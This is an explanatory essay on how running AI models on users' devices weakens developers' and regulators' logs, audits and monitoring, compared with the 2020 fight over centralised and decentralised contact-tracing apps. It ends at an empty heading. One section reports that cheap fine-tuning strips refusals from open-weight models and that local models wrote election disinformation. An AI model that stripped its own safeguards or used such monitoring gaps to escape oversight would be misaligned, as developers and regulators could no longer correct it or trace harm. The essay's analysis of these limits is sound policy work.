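# Privacy and Auditability in the Oversight of On-Device AI

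## What can an overseer no longer see when AI runs on the user's device?

On-device AI runs on the user's own phone, computer, car or other device rather than on the developer's servers. Phones have for years run small models for narrow tasks such as recognising faces in photographs or suggesting the next word on the keyboard. More recently, general-purpose language models like those behind chatbots have become small enough to run on a laptop and, in weaker versions, on a phone.

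People have ordinary reasons to run AI locally. A local model works on an aeroplane, costs nothing per question and keeps confidential text on the device. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a review of the policy problems that local models raise, describes researchers who use them to anonymise radiology reports and lawyers who fear that a client could lose legal privilege because of a cloud provider's logs. But developers also use such logs to find out that their model gives dangerous advice or that somebody is using it for fraud. When the model runs on the user's device, most of those logs are never created. Governments faced an early version of this trade-off in 2020, when they chose between contact-tracing apps that relied on a central server and apps that did the work on each phone.

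### One question, asked twice

Suppose someone asks a hosted chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. The prompt travels encrypted to the provider's data centre, where the provider's software decrypts it and passes it to the model. The provider can then store the prompt, the answer, the account, the time and the exact model version. If the answer turns out to be dangerous, staff can find the record, look for other people who received the same advice and correct the model for everyone. The provider's policies and the law determine how long it keeps such records and which employees may read them. Sokhansanj notes that central platforms can log every prompt and response, and that their operators continuously watch for suspicious patterns of use.

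Now suppose the same person asks the same question of a model stored on a laptop. The laptop loads the model's parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) into memory, computes an answer and displays it. No step needs a network. The prompt and the answer exist in the laptop's memory and perhaps in a chat history on its disk. The user does not need an account, and nobody elsewhere learns when the question was asked, or even that it was asked. An outsider has a fair chance of knowing only the model version, since whoever distributes the model may know which version a device installed.

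### Who controls the software around the model

How much an overseer can no longer see depends on who controls the software around the model. In one arrangement, the platform owner (the company that controls the device's operating system and usually its app store) supplies and manages the model, as Apple does with its Foundation Models and Google does with Gemini Nano. The company installs the model, updates it and can withdraw it, so it knows roughly which version is running where. It can also collect telemetry, the reports that a device sends back about how its software is working. Other companies' apps can call the built-in model, and those apps handle both the prompt and the answer.

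An app developer can instead ship a model inside the app. The app's own code then handles every prompt, and running the model locally does not stop that code from copying the prompts to the developer's server. On-device processing removes the need to send data away, but someone still has to check whether the data stays on the device.

The third possibility is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. The user chooses the model and the program that runs it, and can retrain the model at home. The hosting site can count downloads but can't track what users do with the model afterward.

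| | Hosted chatbot | Model managed by the platform owner | Model shipped inside an app | Open-weight model the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see prompts and answers | Provider | The app that calls the model; the platform owner only if the device reports them | App developer, if the app uploads them | User |
| Who can see account and time | Provider | Platform owner, if telemetry includes them | App developer, if the app reports them | User |
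| Who knows the model version | Provider | Platform owner | App developer | User |
| Who can change the model | Provider, at once | Platform owner, by update | App developer, by update | User |

In many products, the device answers easy requests with a local model and passes harder ones to a model on a server. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) simulated a router, the software that decides where each request goes, and found that it cut energy use, computing and cost by 60–80% compared with sending everything to the cloud. A router that chose correctly only 80% of the time still achieved about 80% of the possible savings.

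In the mixed case, the server receives only the requests that the router classed as hard, so an overseer who reads its logs sees a skewed sample. If the router classes the question about the two medicines as easy and the local model gives a confident wrong answer, the server has no record of the exchange. The operator may also have chosen to make itself unable to read the requests that do arrive. Apple, for example, built its Private Cloud Compute servers with the aim of preventing its own staff from reading what users send.

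### Techniques for recovering part of the view

Federated learning is one of several techniques that let an organisation learn from many devices without reading the data on each. It trains one shared model on the data of many devices or institutions. Each device downloads the current model, improves it on local data and sends back only the changes to the model, which the organiser combines into the next version.

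Those changes can still leak information about the data behind them, so organisers often add secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets a server learn the sum of many contributions but no single contribution. In a common design, each phone adds random masks to its numbers, and the masks cancel when the server adds everything up.

Even a sum can reveal information about one person, for instance if only one member of a group has a rare illness. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's data, and organisations usually meet it by adding random noise. Noise that barely changes a count of a million phones can obscure a count of three, so rare failures are the hardest to find under this protection.

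The remaining two techniques concern machines more than statistics. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. It lets a company process data on its own server while keeping its administrators out.

In remote attestation, hardware provides a signed proof of which software it is running. A phone can require this proof before sending a request to a server. The proof identifies the program, but the program may still have faults.

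### What overseers are trying to do

An overseer may want to find failures, such as the bad advice about medicines, a crash, or a model that works worse in some languages than in others. It may also want to find misuse, such as a fraudster using a model to write hundreds of phishing emails. Or it may need to establish who is responsible for some harm by finding out which version of the model answered, what exactly the user asked, and whether anyone had altered the model.

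The provider of a hosted service is best placed to do all of this. A regulator can demand the provider's records, and outside researchers can at least test the service with their own prompts. On-device AI splits these roles among several parties. The developer of an in-app model may know how it was trained but nothing about how it is used. The platform owner controls updates and telemetry for its own model but has little insight into models bundled with apps. A regulator can ask either company for records, but neither can provide records that were never created. After an accident, the best evidence may be on a single laptop held by the victim or the culprit, who can delete it.

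"Oversight" can mean auditing a system, which is checking that its software and models do what their makers say, or monitoring its use, which is learning what people do with it, either in total or person by person. An auditor can test a phone bought from a shop with invented questions, without involving any real users. Monitoring always draws on information about real people, however well the techniques above disguise it. The privacy objection to oversight therefore applies mostly to monitoring and much less to audits.

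Audits and telemetry also each leave a gap that the other would have to fill. An auditor who asks a model thousands of questions about medicines can measure how often it gets those questions wrong, but not how many people ask such questions or what they do with the answers. Telemetry might show that users in one country abandon their conversations unusually often without indicating why.

On a hosted service, the same logs serve for both auditing a model and monitoring its use, so the difference seldom matters. On the device, the arrangements that are easier to audit are harder to monitor. An open-weight model is the easiest to audit, because any researcher can download and examine the full set of parameters, but it is the hardest to monitor. The audit also covers only the published file, and a user's altered copy may behave quite differently. A model managed by the platform owner is easier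 to monitor, because the company could count a good deal of activity through telemetry, but outsiders can inspect only as much as the company allows.

### The assumption of central hosting

Sokhansanj argues that AI governance has rested on a largely implicit assumption that models run in data centres under identifiable operators. Companies' safeguards (hidden instructions to the model, content filters, monitoring, quick repairs) all depend on a server the company controls. Government rules rest on the same assumption. The EU's AI Act puts its heavier duties on developers of models with systemic risk, one sign of which is training that used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. China requires service providers to file their algorithms with the government and label synthetic content. None of this has much effect on a copy of a model running offline in somebody's house. To tell whether that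 copy is analysing private data or producing deepfakes, the authorities would have to monitor personal computers, which Sokhansanj considers impractical and a violation of individual rights.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo this, and once a user has downloaded a model, nobody outside can see the change. Sokhansanj cites one group that removed nearly all the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Another needed 100 examples and an hour on a single consumer graphics card to make Meta's Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe prompt it had originally refused. General performance suffered little in either case. Sokhansanj also ran a small comparison as an illustration, not a rigorous test. Cloud services refused to write election disinformation, except for Mistral's chatbot, which refused for French elections but complied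 for American ones. Local models generally complied. They mostly declined to produce material on violent revolution, but one whose safeguards had been removed by a third party supplied instructions for attacks.

The diagnosis is persuasive for open-weight models but weaker for other on-device models. Gemini Nano and in-app models still have a company behind them that can issue updates and respond to regulators. Even open-weight models mostly come from known firms that train them in data centres, so rules about training still have some effect. That effect is weakening because developers can now train a small model on the output of a large one, and a threshold set by training computation may well cover only the large one. Sokhansanj concedes that the evidence on misuse of local models is limited. Such misuse is difficult to trace, and researchers have mostly studied closed frontier models,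 so the case for actual harm relies on extrapolation.

### How capable local models are in late 2026

This matters because local models are now capable. In August 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, a common degree of compression, the model needs about 14 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold. It scored 52 on the then-current version of the Intelligence Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compiles from a range of tests. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, pointed out that this equalled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and fell one point short of open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. The leader that month, Claude Opus 5, scored 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By November Willison was running the Qwen model on a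 laptop.

The index has since moved to harder tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, the same model scores 20 on the new scale, against a median of 11 for comparable models. Alibaba has already released a successor. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best open-weight model that a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory could run, and found that the top score on an earlier version of the index rose 4.7-fold between May 2024 and May 2026 on unchanged hardware.

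The research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by four months on average in the first part of 2026, but many of those open models are far too large for a laptop. For models that fit on one gaming graphics card, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months in August 2025. It added that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real work may be longer.

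Evidence on everyday questions points the same way. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran more than 20 local models on about a million standalone questions, half of them real prompts to ChatGPT, and reported that local models could handle 88.7%. That figure assumes each question goes to the local model that answers it best. Individual models averaged between 49.6% and 71.4%, and the best of them, GPT-OSS-120B, needs a machine with a lot of memory. The models date from 2025, so today's would presumably do better. For chat prompts, the study compared the local models' answers with those of a large open-weight model, which is a lower standard than the best closed systems.

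Practitioners disagree about how well local models handle longer tasks. Boykis (2026), in *Running local models is good now*, used Google's Gemma 4 on a four-year-old Mac for agentic coding, in which the model plans and carries out a series of programming steps, and estimated that it had about 75% of the accuracy and speed of frontier models. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, ran local Qwen models in a small software business and recovered the price of the graphics card within two or three months. Ellis still would not trust the models unsupervised, because they fell into endless loops and made things up, especially in versions compressed to fit consumer hardware. Both accounts date from June 2026, before Qwen3.8, but the point about compression probably still applies, so a model's score at full precision in a data centre may overstate how well the compressed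 version performs on a laptop.

Phones are well behind laptops. In September 2026, the best open-weight model with fewer than 4 billion parameters, MiniCPM5-2B, scored 15 on the index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The index had changed slightly since Qwen3.8 scored 52, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. A phone maker that wants to offer more than a model of that size can do has to send some requests to a server, so phones will probably use the mixed arrangement for now. Laptop owners can already do a good share of their work without a server.

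## What did the two contact-tracing designs let a health authority see?

Contact tracing means finding the people whom an infected person may have infected, so that they can isolate or get tested. In early 2020 health workers did this mainly by interview. Interviews took time, and patients couldn't name strangers they had been near, such as a passenger in the next seat. The delay mattered because, according to *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020), about half of transmission happens before the first symptoms.

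Phones could help trace contacts who were strangers. A phone can broadcast a short code over Bluetooth, record the codes of nearby phones and estimate from the signal how close they were. The main European proposals all did this, and all kept the recorded codes on the phone until somebody tested positive. A server then works out who was exposed in a central design, while in a decentralised design each phone works out whether its owner was exposed.

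The best-known decentralised protocol was DP-3T, by Troncoso and colleagues. The centralised protocols included ROBERT, from the French research institute Inria and Germany's Fraunhofer AISEC, and PEPP-PT-NTK, a closely related German design. All three groups began in one project, PEPP-PT, which went public on 1 April 2020. The DP-3T researchers soon left, complaining that the project was not transparent, and the argument moved to the press and social media. This account comes from *Centralized or Decentralized?* (Vaudenay, 2020), a critical comparison by a cryptographer at EPFL, the Swiss university where Troncoso also worked.

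The contact-tracing proposals differed greatly in what their servers held, though all of them combined a server with many phones. Because of that shared structure, Inria's chief executive, Bruno Sportisse, disliked the labels "centralised" and "decentralised". He argued that every proposal was both, in remarks that appear in IPS News' *France’s Inria and Germany’s Fraunhofer detail their ROBERT contact-tracing protocol*.

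### A train journey under DP-3T

Suppose Ana and Ben, two strangers, sit a metre apart on a train for half an hour on Tuesday. Ana falls ill on Thursday and tests positive on Friday. Both their phones run an app built on the low-cost version of DP-3T, the simplest of the three versions that Troncoso and colleagues describe.

Ana's phone makes a new secret key each day by applying a hash function, H, to the key of the day before:

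K(Wednesday) = H(K(Tuesday))

A hash function is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Because each day's key is the hash of the previous day's, anyone who has Tuesday's key can work out Wednesday's and Thursday's, but not Monday's.

From each day's key the phone generates the identifiers that it will broadcast that day. If it changes identifier every 15 minutes, it needs 24 × 60 / 15 = 96 of them:

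ID₁, ID₂, …, ID₉₆ = PRG(PRF(K, "broadcast key"))

The pseudorandom function PRF turns the key and a fixed public phrase into a random-looking number. The pseudorandom generator PRG stretches that number into 96 identifiers of 16 bytes each, which the phone broadcasts in random order. Without the key, nobody can tell from the identifiers that two came from the same phone, so a shop with a Bluetooth receiver can't use them to recognise Ana when she comes back in the afternoon.

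Ben's phone receives two or three of Ana's identifiers during the ride. It stores each one with the date and a measurement of the signal, and deletes the entries after 14 days.

On Friday the health authority authorises Ana to report. Epidemiologists estimated that people became contagious one to three days before their symptoms, so suppose the authority chooses Tuesday as the start of her contagious period. Ana's phone uploads Tuesday's key and the date, which total 34 bytes and contain nothing about Ben. The phone then deletes the key and replaces it with a new random one, so that nobody can use the published key to track her next week.

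Ben's phone downloads Ana's key along with those of other patients. It applies H to get the keys for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, regenerates the 96 identifiers for each day, and checks them against those it recorded that day. It finds the matches from Tuesday and combines their signal measurements into an exposure score. If the score passes the health authority's threshold, Ben sees a warning. The authority learns about Ben only if he contacts it.

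With the low-cost version, each phone would have downloaded 0.19 megabytes a day at the German peak of 6,294 new daily cases. A second version, which stops observers from linking a patient's identifiers to one another and lets the patient leave out chosen periods, such as Friday night, would have needed 17.29 megabytes. The third version changes keys every few hours, and its download size falls between the other two. The framework that Apple and Google built into their phones closely resembled this third version but used one new key a day.

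### The same journey with a central server

Under ROBERT, both phones register with a server when their owners install the app. The server gives each phone a permanent pseudonym, a 40-bit number. It then makes the phone's identifiers by encrypting the pseudonym and the time slot number together, under a key that only the server holds. Ben's phone collects these identifiers in batches and broadcasts them. The server can decrypt any of them to recover Ben's pseudonym.

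When Ana tests positive, she receives an authorisation code, and her phone uploads the identifiers it received from other phones, including Ben's, with the times. *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems* (Morio, Esiyok and colleagues, 2022) describes what the server does next. It checks the authorisation, decrypts each identifier to recover the pseudonym and the time slot, compares the slot with the time that Ana's phone reported, and verifies a cryptographic tag showing that the broadcast came from Ben's phone. It then adds the slot to a list of exposed periods under Ben's pseudonym.

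The server calculates Ben's risk score from that list and from the duration and signal strength of each contact. The list may also hold slots from other patients' uploads. Ben's phone regularly checks his status with the server and receives a 1 if the score is over the threshold or a 0 if it isn't. Ben does not find out when the contact took place.

PEPP-PT-NTK works much the same way until the last step. Its server sends the warning to Ben's phone without waiting for a request, so it must be able to reach the phone behind the pseudonym. OpenTrace, the published code related to Singapore's TraceTogether app, shares this feature.

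| Who is looking | DP-3T, low-cost version | ROBERT | PEPP-PT-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server | Ana's keys from Tuesday on, and her network address as she uploads; nothing about Ben | A pseudonym for every user; the pseudonym and time slot of everyone Ana's phone heard; Ana's own identity in the system too, unless something hides where the upload came from | The same, with each upload tied to Ana's pseudonym, and which phones to warn |
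| The health authority | Ana's test result; Ben only if he gets in touch | Ana's test result, and whatever the server's operator passes on | As for ROBERT |
| Other users | Ben sees a warning; with a modified app he can also find out when he was near the patient | Ben sees a warning; to narrow down the time he would need many accounts | As for ROBERT |
| An eavesdropper with Bluetooth receivers | Once Ana's keys are public, her movements past the receivers from Tuesday to Friday | Nobody's movements without the server's key; any user's with it | As for ROBERT |

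The health authority's row is short in every column, but a health service that runs the server, or can direct whoever does, also sees what is in the server's row. Britain at first planned a central app, and The Guardian's *How the UK’s centralised Covid-19 app differs from decentralised apps* (2020) explained that after an upload the NHS would know which phones had detected which others, and could use this to study how fast the virus was spreading. An authority running DP-3T would know how many patients had uploaded keys. It could not tell from the system how many warnings those uploads had produced, because a warned phone like Ben's does not report back.

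### "Easier to audit"

Christophe Fraser, an epidemiologist advising the NHS's digital unit, made the best-known case for the central design in an April 2020 BBC interview. MacRumors' *UK Pursues Centralized Coronavirus Contact Tracing App, Rejects Apple-Google Solution* (2020) reported Fraser as saying that with this design it was "easier to audit the system and adapt it more quickly as scientific evidence accumulates". Fraser added that the main aim was to warn the people most likely to have caught the virus, but not those at much lower risk, and that a central system would probably do this better.

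Ben's case illustrates what Fraser had in mind. In April 2020 nobody knew how dangerous half an hour at one metre was compared with ten minutes at three. A central server holds a record of Ben's contact and could in principle match it with his own test a week later. With enough such cases, epidemiologists could see which kinds of contact led to infections and adjust the threshold accordingly. The government gave a similar reason in the answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, saying that the central model offered the most flexibility for managing the disease and gave the NHS "a clear picture of which phones have been in close contact".

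The second half of Fraser's claim, about adapting quickly, is weaker than the first. Under DP-3T, each phone fetches the health authority's latest parameters before it calculates a score, so the authority can change a threshold without releasing a new version of the app. A comparison by the Tony Blair Institute instead described decentralised systems as updating their risk model through new versions of the app, and central ones as changing parameters on the server. It is harder for the authority to choose a new threshold when no one can see what effect the old one had.

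"Audit" is also a misleading word for what Fraser wanted, which was to monitor, in aggregate, how the alerts performed among real users. The decentralised design is mostly better for auditing in the strict sense, because its server only passes keys along and the calculation takes place in an app that any capable researcher can reverse-engineer. Troncoso and colleagues assume that developers would not secretly alter the app, because outsiders would notice. Outsiders can't check a central server in the same way. Morio and colleagues read the published code of the French ROBERT server but couldn't be sure the real server was running it. ROBERT's designers assume in their specification that the server is secure and that trusted outside bodies, such as data protection and cybersecurity agencies, regularly audit it.

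The decentralised design did make monitoring harder, though. Britain's NHS COVID-19 app, launched later in 2020, used the decentralised framework from Apple and Google. Kendall (2026), one of the researchers who evaluated it, reports that it cut cases by about 14% or 25% in its first three months, depending on the method, and attributes much of the uncertainty to the app's private design and the limited data it collected. Both estimates indicate a substantial benefit, so the evaluators could answer the main question without a central record of contacts. Answering questions like Fraser's, about which alerts were worth sending, requires finer data.

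Contact-tracing apps did less to interrupt infections than people had hoped. In *Privacy versus Public Health?*, White and van Basshuysen (2021) blame this partly on the choice of decentralised designs. They think a decentralised app cannot warn people quickly without also raising too many false alarms, whereas a central app could. Their claim is about what a well-run central app might have achieved, and the effect of the design is hard to separate from the other reasons why apps disappointed. Both people need the app, and the patient needs a prompt test and then has to agree to upload data.

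*Covid 19 contact tracing*, a paper on efficacy and privacy, points out that a privacy-preserving app can't give health workers the details they would need to contact people at risk directly. If a user dismisses the app's warning, no health worker will call to follow up.

### Other uses of a central record

The first objection to the central design is that the server can combine uploads into a map of who met whom and when, which Troncoso and colleagues call an interaction graph. Ana's upload records that her phone was near Ben's at a certain time on Tuesday. When one of Ana's colleagues tests positive, a second upload overlaps with the first, and the server can join the two. People who never test positive appear on the graph because someone they met did.

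Pseudonyms offer limited protection here, because someone with another partial map of social ties that includes names may be able to match the two and identify people. The server's key also decrypts every identifier, so anyone with the key and a set of Bluetooth receivers could follow a user's past and future movements, whether or not the user had ever been ill.

ROBERT's designers treated the authority as "honest-but-curious", meaning they assumed it would not alter the protocol or install spying devices but might use the data it held to re-identify people or work out their contacts. They suggested passing uploads through a mixnet, a network that shuffles messages so the server can't see who sent which. Troncoso and colleagues thought such measures would be ineffective in ROBERT's case. According to Morio and colleagues, nobody deployed a mixnet in practice.

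People who had no part in creating a record may also want access to it. Troncoso and colleagues argued that no court or police force could obtain a list of contacts from the DP-3T server, because the server did not have one. They also cited European data protection law, which requires a system's makers to process only the personal data necessary for its purpose. They considered a technical limit a better guard than a promise against new uses after the crisis.

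Ministers in Singapore had said that the authorities would use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing. But on 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, the minister of state for home affairs, told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations under the country's general criminal procedure code. The next day Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the programme, said that the police had already done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, parliament passed a law in February that restricted such use to serious crimes, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping.

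The police obtained TraceTogether data through an ordinary police power, which they could do because the data existed and the government could read it. Nobody had hacked the system or changed its protocol. The episode is good evidence that an official assurance about how data will be used can fail without anyone intending to break it. It offers little evidence of mass surveillance, since the known use was narrow and the new law restricted it further.

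Police could learn about people's encounters from a decentralised app too. TraceTogether, like DP-3T, kept encounters on the phone until an upload. If police seized a TraceTogether phone, the Singaporean government could identify people from the stored codes. Under DP-3T, most of the codes on Ben's phone would be meaningless to anyone, but police who also seized Ana's phone could use its keys to show that the two had been near each other. Vaudenay argues that the decentralised design is worse on this point, because its phones keep the means of reconstructing their own identifiers for a couple of weeks, whereas phones in a centralised system erase theirs after use.

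### Who can fake an alert

The specification *ROBERT* considers robustness as well as privacy, and warns that fully decentralised schemes face serious problems of robustness against malicious users. Morio and colleagues tested this claim for false alerts. They modelled ROBERT, DP-3T and Germany's Corona-Warn-App in Tamarin, a program that searches a protocol for attacks and, once researchers have listed them all, proves that the model allows no others. They found 27 patterns of attack and concluded that ROBERT was the more vulnerable to someone trying to alarm large numbers of people.

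The reason is that patients upload different things under the two designs. Under ROBERT, patients upload the identifiers their phones received, so a dishonest patient can add identifiers that friends collected elsewhere or that an antenna picked up at a railway station. Someone with a stolen authorisation code can do the same without being infected. On a copy of the French server that Morio and colleagues set up from the published code, these codes stayed valid for eight days, and one upload could contain more than a million identifiers. Under DP-3T, patients upload only their own phones' keys. To give Ben a false alert, an attacker has to transmit something near him, which is harder to do on a large scale and easier to detect.

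An operator could watch for suspiciously large uploads, and Vaudenay counts countermeasures "by accounting and auditing" as an advantage of central systems. The limit would have to be generous, however, because a cashier in a busy supermarket may really pass hundreds or thousands of phones. ROBERT did better in one respect, because it rejects an identifier that arrives more than a few seconds late, whereas the low-cost version of DP-3T accepts one that an attacker recorded and replayed at any time on the same day. The study did not cover privacy or contacts that the systems failed to report.

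### What DP-3T declined to find out

Troncoso and colleagues listed three things their system would not try to do, each of which a health authority might reasonably have wanted.

The system would not follow patients after their diagnosis or check that they stayed at home. Its designers assumed that people who tested positive would act responsibly, and judged that catching the few who didn't was not worth the loss of privacy for the majority who did. The system also recorded no locations, so it couldn't have detected whether someone was out in public.

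The system also would not look for hotspots, the places where many infected people had been. Finding them would have required location data, which is highly sensitive and very difficult to publish safely. Leaving out location data let the designers limit the system to a single purpose and a small amount of data.

Only the refusal to supply research data bears on Fraser's argument, and the designers came to it late. Earlier versions of the DP-3T paper had included data-sharing with epidemiologists as a secondary purpose. The designers removed it in the 25 May version and promised a separate analysis of the privacy implications. By then, Vaudenay reports, the PEPP-PT-NTK team had shown that this option would disclose part of the social graph, the same disclosure that critics objected to in central servers.

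Troncoso and colleagues gave two reasons. The first was that a pandemic was a bad time to combine an untested technology with a wish for new scientific data. The second was that the data would be less useful than hoped, because records of phones near each other do not show who infected whom, or whether the virus travelled by touch or hung in the air. That is correct, but it doesn't fully answer Fraser, who needed less than that. To set a threshold, it would help to know what share of people with a given kind of contact later tested positive, and proximity records joined to test results could suggest that without tracing any single infection. The argument about timing is stronger, and it leaves open the possibility of collecting some of the data later, by a method that someone has examined on its own merits.

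### Vaudenay's objection and DP-3T's answer

In April 2020 hundreds of researchers signed a joint statement urging governments to reject any solution that could reconstruct invasive information about the population, such as a social graph. It named four decentralised protocols, including DP-3T, as privacy-preserving. France's data protection authority, meanwhile, approved ROBERT. Vaudenay thought the statement was wrong about the four protocols. Vaudenay argued that centralised systems endanger the anonymity of all users if the authority is malicious or somebody breaks into its server, while decentralised systems endanger the anonymity of diagnosed people and can be attacked by anyone.

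That second danger follows from Ben's download. Ana's key is public, so a hotel that logged Bluetooth identifiers at its reception desk could later check which guests had reported an infection, and might sell that information to an insurer. Nobody would notice, because the hotel only records Bluetooth signals and downloads the same file as everyone else. Vaudenay also describes an attack in which a person obtains formal proof that they met somebody who was later diagnosed, which they could use for blackmail or a lawsuit. Central systems have an equivalent weakness, since an attacker can open many accounts, use each one briefly and wait to see which receives a warning, but the server's operator has a chance of spotting the accounts.

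Vaudenay called the exposure of the social graph in central systems "a terrible property" but considered the usual claim about it exaggerated. The server would receive only the pseudonyms of people at risk if ROBERT's anonymous channels worked. If they failed, the system would expose to the server the contacts of those who had reported, which is still far from everybody's. Morio and colleagues report that no mixnet went into service, so the worse case is the relevant one.

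Vaudenay concluded that there are too many kinds of attack to rank the two designs objectively, and that neither protected privacy to an acceptable degree. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Pandemic Contact Tracing Apps* (2020) attributes part of the disagreement to the protocols' fundamentally different assumptions about the adversary. DP-3T will appeal to someone who fears the state, but may not to someone who fears neighbours and employers. Vaudenay also suggests, based on reasoning about incentives rather than data on what people did, that a privacy-minded person is more likely to take full part in a centralised system, because under a decentralised one that person might install the app but refuse to report a diagnosis.

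White and van Basshuysen compared the designs by how likely a breach was and how much harm it would do, and concluded that a central app might carry the lower ethical risk overall. The Inria team tried to avoid choosing between the two designs with DESIRE, which Castelluccia, Bielova and colleagues (2020) presented as an evolution of ROBERT. In DESIRE, phones create a secret token for each encounter and the server only estimates the risk. Troncoso and colleagues agreed that this would hide the interaction graph if everything worked, but thought the anonymous uploads it relied on would be difficult to achieve.

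They responded on the exposure of patients in the same paper of 25 May, less than three weeks after Vaudenay's, and accepted that the attack exists. Any system that tells Ben he was near an infected person gives him a clue to who it was, and they conceded that under DP-3T a technically skilled Ben with a modified app needs no extra accounts to find the time of the meeting. But they disputed how much this mattered, arguing that friends and family would tell Ben anyway and that strangers would be hard to identify without something like face recognition. They said the people mainly at risk were those he saw regularly but barely knew, such as a supermarket cashier or someone on the same bus each morning, and that identifying them in this way would probably be illegal.

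The reply is convincing about Ben but less so about the hotel, which has its guests' names on file and may well not fear prosecution for something no one can detect. To stop such attackers, Troncoso and colleagues proposed that the server could encrypt the list of patients' keys so that only a trusted execution environment inside each phone could read it. The phone would still find its matches, but neither its owner nor a hotel could look through the list. The researchers thought this was worth adding in a later version. It would need the agreement of Apple and Google and, on Android, of manufacturers such as Samsung and Huawei.

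## How did Apple and Google come to settle the choice?

A contact-tracing app has to exchange Bluetooth codes all day, including while the phone is locked in a pocket or bag. iPhones did not allow this. Apple restricts what an app can do with Bluetooth when it isn't on screen, so that companies can't track people covertly, and the restriction also applied to health apps. iPhone users of apps like Singapore's TraceTogether had to keep the phone unlocked with the app open, which drained the battery and gave anyone who picked up the phone access to it. Michael Veale, a law lecturer at University College London and one of the designers of DP-3T, writes in *Data Justice and COVID-19* (Taylor, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) that this crippled participation. Google was less strict about Android, as The Conversation noted, so the decision lay mostly with Apple.

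On 10 April 2020 Apple and Google announced what became the Exposure Notification system. It moved the exchange of codes into the operating system, where it could run in the background, and gave health authorities' apps an interface to it. The companies deliberately designed the interface so that it never gave an app the list of codes the phone had received. ROBERT needs that list from every patient, so no authority could build a central design on the interface.

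### The terms of use

Authorities also had to accept a contract. Google's terms of 4 May (Google, 2020) allowed one app per country, unless the country had a regional approach, and the app had to come from a public health authority or have its backing. The app could not ask for the phone's location or require users to provide personal data to receive warnings. The authority could keep patients' uploaded keys for at most 30 days and could not use the system to link one person with another. Google also banned any use for law enforcement or quarantine enforcement, which would have covered the Singapore police's use of TraceTogether data.

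Apple (2020) described similar conditions in a letter to US state attorneys general and added that it verified each health authority itself. At the time, its App Store carried seven contact-tracing apps for the United States, none of which used the new interface.

A government could at least argue about a clause in a contract, but it could do nothing about a function that Apple had not built. Veale offers a charitable reading, in which putting the restriction into the operating system made it harder for the companies to give in to a government later, because nobody can safely make quick changes to how a phone's core sensors work.

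Together, the interface and the terms determined how much a health authority could monitor. An authority could still invite users to share data, as Ireland did to measure how well its app worked. But the system had no built-in way to count warnings until Apple and Google added their own analytics.

### Germany, Britain and France

Germany gave way first. Its government wanted health authorities to control the tracing data, and on Friday 24 April 2020 it still backed PEPP-PT. That system's centralised design would have required Apple to change the iPhone's settings. Two days later Helge Braun, the chancellor's chief of staff, and Jens Spahn, the health minister, announced a "strongly decentralised" app instead. A senior government source told the Reuters reporters Busvine and Rinke that there was no alternative once Apple refused to make the change.

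DW's *Germany U-turns on coronavirus app* (2020) put more weight on pressure over privacy, including the researchers' joint statement of that Monday. Berlin still backed PEPP-PT four days after the statement, so the criticism alone was probably not enough, though research partners were also leaving the project. The health authorities lost their central record, but the new app could still invite users to share a phone number or their symptoms.

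Britain held out for nearly eight weeks longer. NHSX, the health service's digital unit, wanted a central record for the reasons Fraser had given. Veale reports that it also wanted the record so that it could experiment with detecting fraudulent reports, since tests were slow to arrive and the app would let people report symptoms without a test result. Trials began on the Isle of Wight on 5 May, and the app soon turned out to be failing to detect locked iPhones.

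On 18 June the government abandoned the design in an announcement titled *Next phase of NHS coronavirus (COVID-19) app announced*. Chatham House, a London policy institute, records that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, called Apple "intransigent" and said it would not make the change that the NHS app needed. Another difficulty, according to Dido Harding, who led the test and trace programme, was that neither the NHS app nor the version built on Apple and Google's system yet worked reliably enough to tell people to isolate for two weeks.

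The health minister Lord Bethell said in a House of Lords answer on 22 June that the abandoned app had cost £11.8 million, according to Digital Health's *Tory peer reveals NHS contact-tracing app has cost £11.8m to date* (2020). A written answer eight days later, in Parallel Parliament's *Contact Tracing* (2020), put the cost at £10.8 million and said that the Isle of Wight trial had produced information useful for the new app. Digital Health's *Total cost of NHS contact-tracing app set to top £35 million* (2020) reported that the government expected to spend another £25 million on the replacement that year. The new app launched on 24 September with a check-in feature for pubs and other venues, and people had downloaded it 19 million times by the end of October.

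France kept its centralised design. Its government said it wanted to protect patients from a technically skilled neighbour who could work out which contact was infected. Vaudenay saw much the same danger in DP-3T, but Veale considers it a niche attack that affects every Bluetooth system to some degree. On 27 May the digital minister, Cédric O, told the National Assembly that France and Britain were the only two European countries building apps without Apple and Google's help, and also the only two with nuclear weapons. Britain gave up that approach to its app three weeks later.

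France got the centralised design it wanted, but its app was subject to the iPhone's ordinary limits on Bluetooth. The app was also largely incompatible with its neighbours' decentralised apps, at a time when governments hoped to reopen Europe's borders with apps that worked across them. Each country that switched to a decentralised design added to the pressure on the rest.

Governments that adopted the interface did not necessarily like how they had come to it. Ministers from Germany and four other EU states (France, Italy, Spain and Portugal) signed a joint letter on tracing apps. According to iMore's *Five EU states criticize Apple and Google 'imposing technical standards'*, they called the companies' approach a misstep and a missed opportunity.

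### The blocked update and the shutdown

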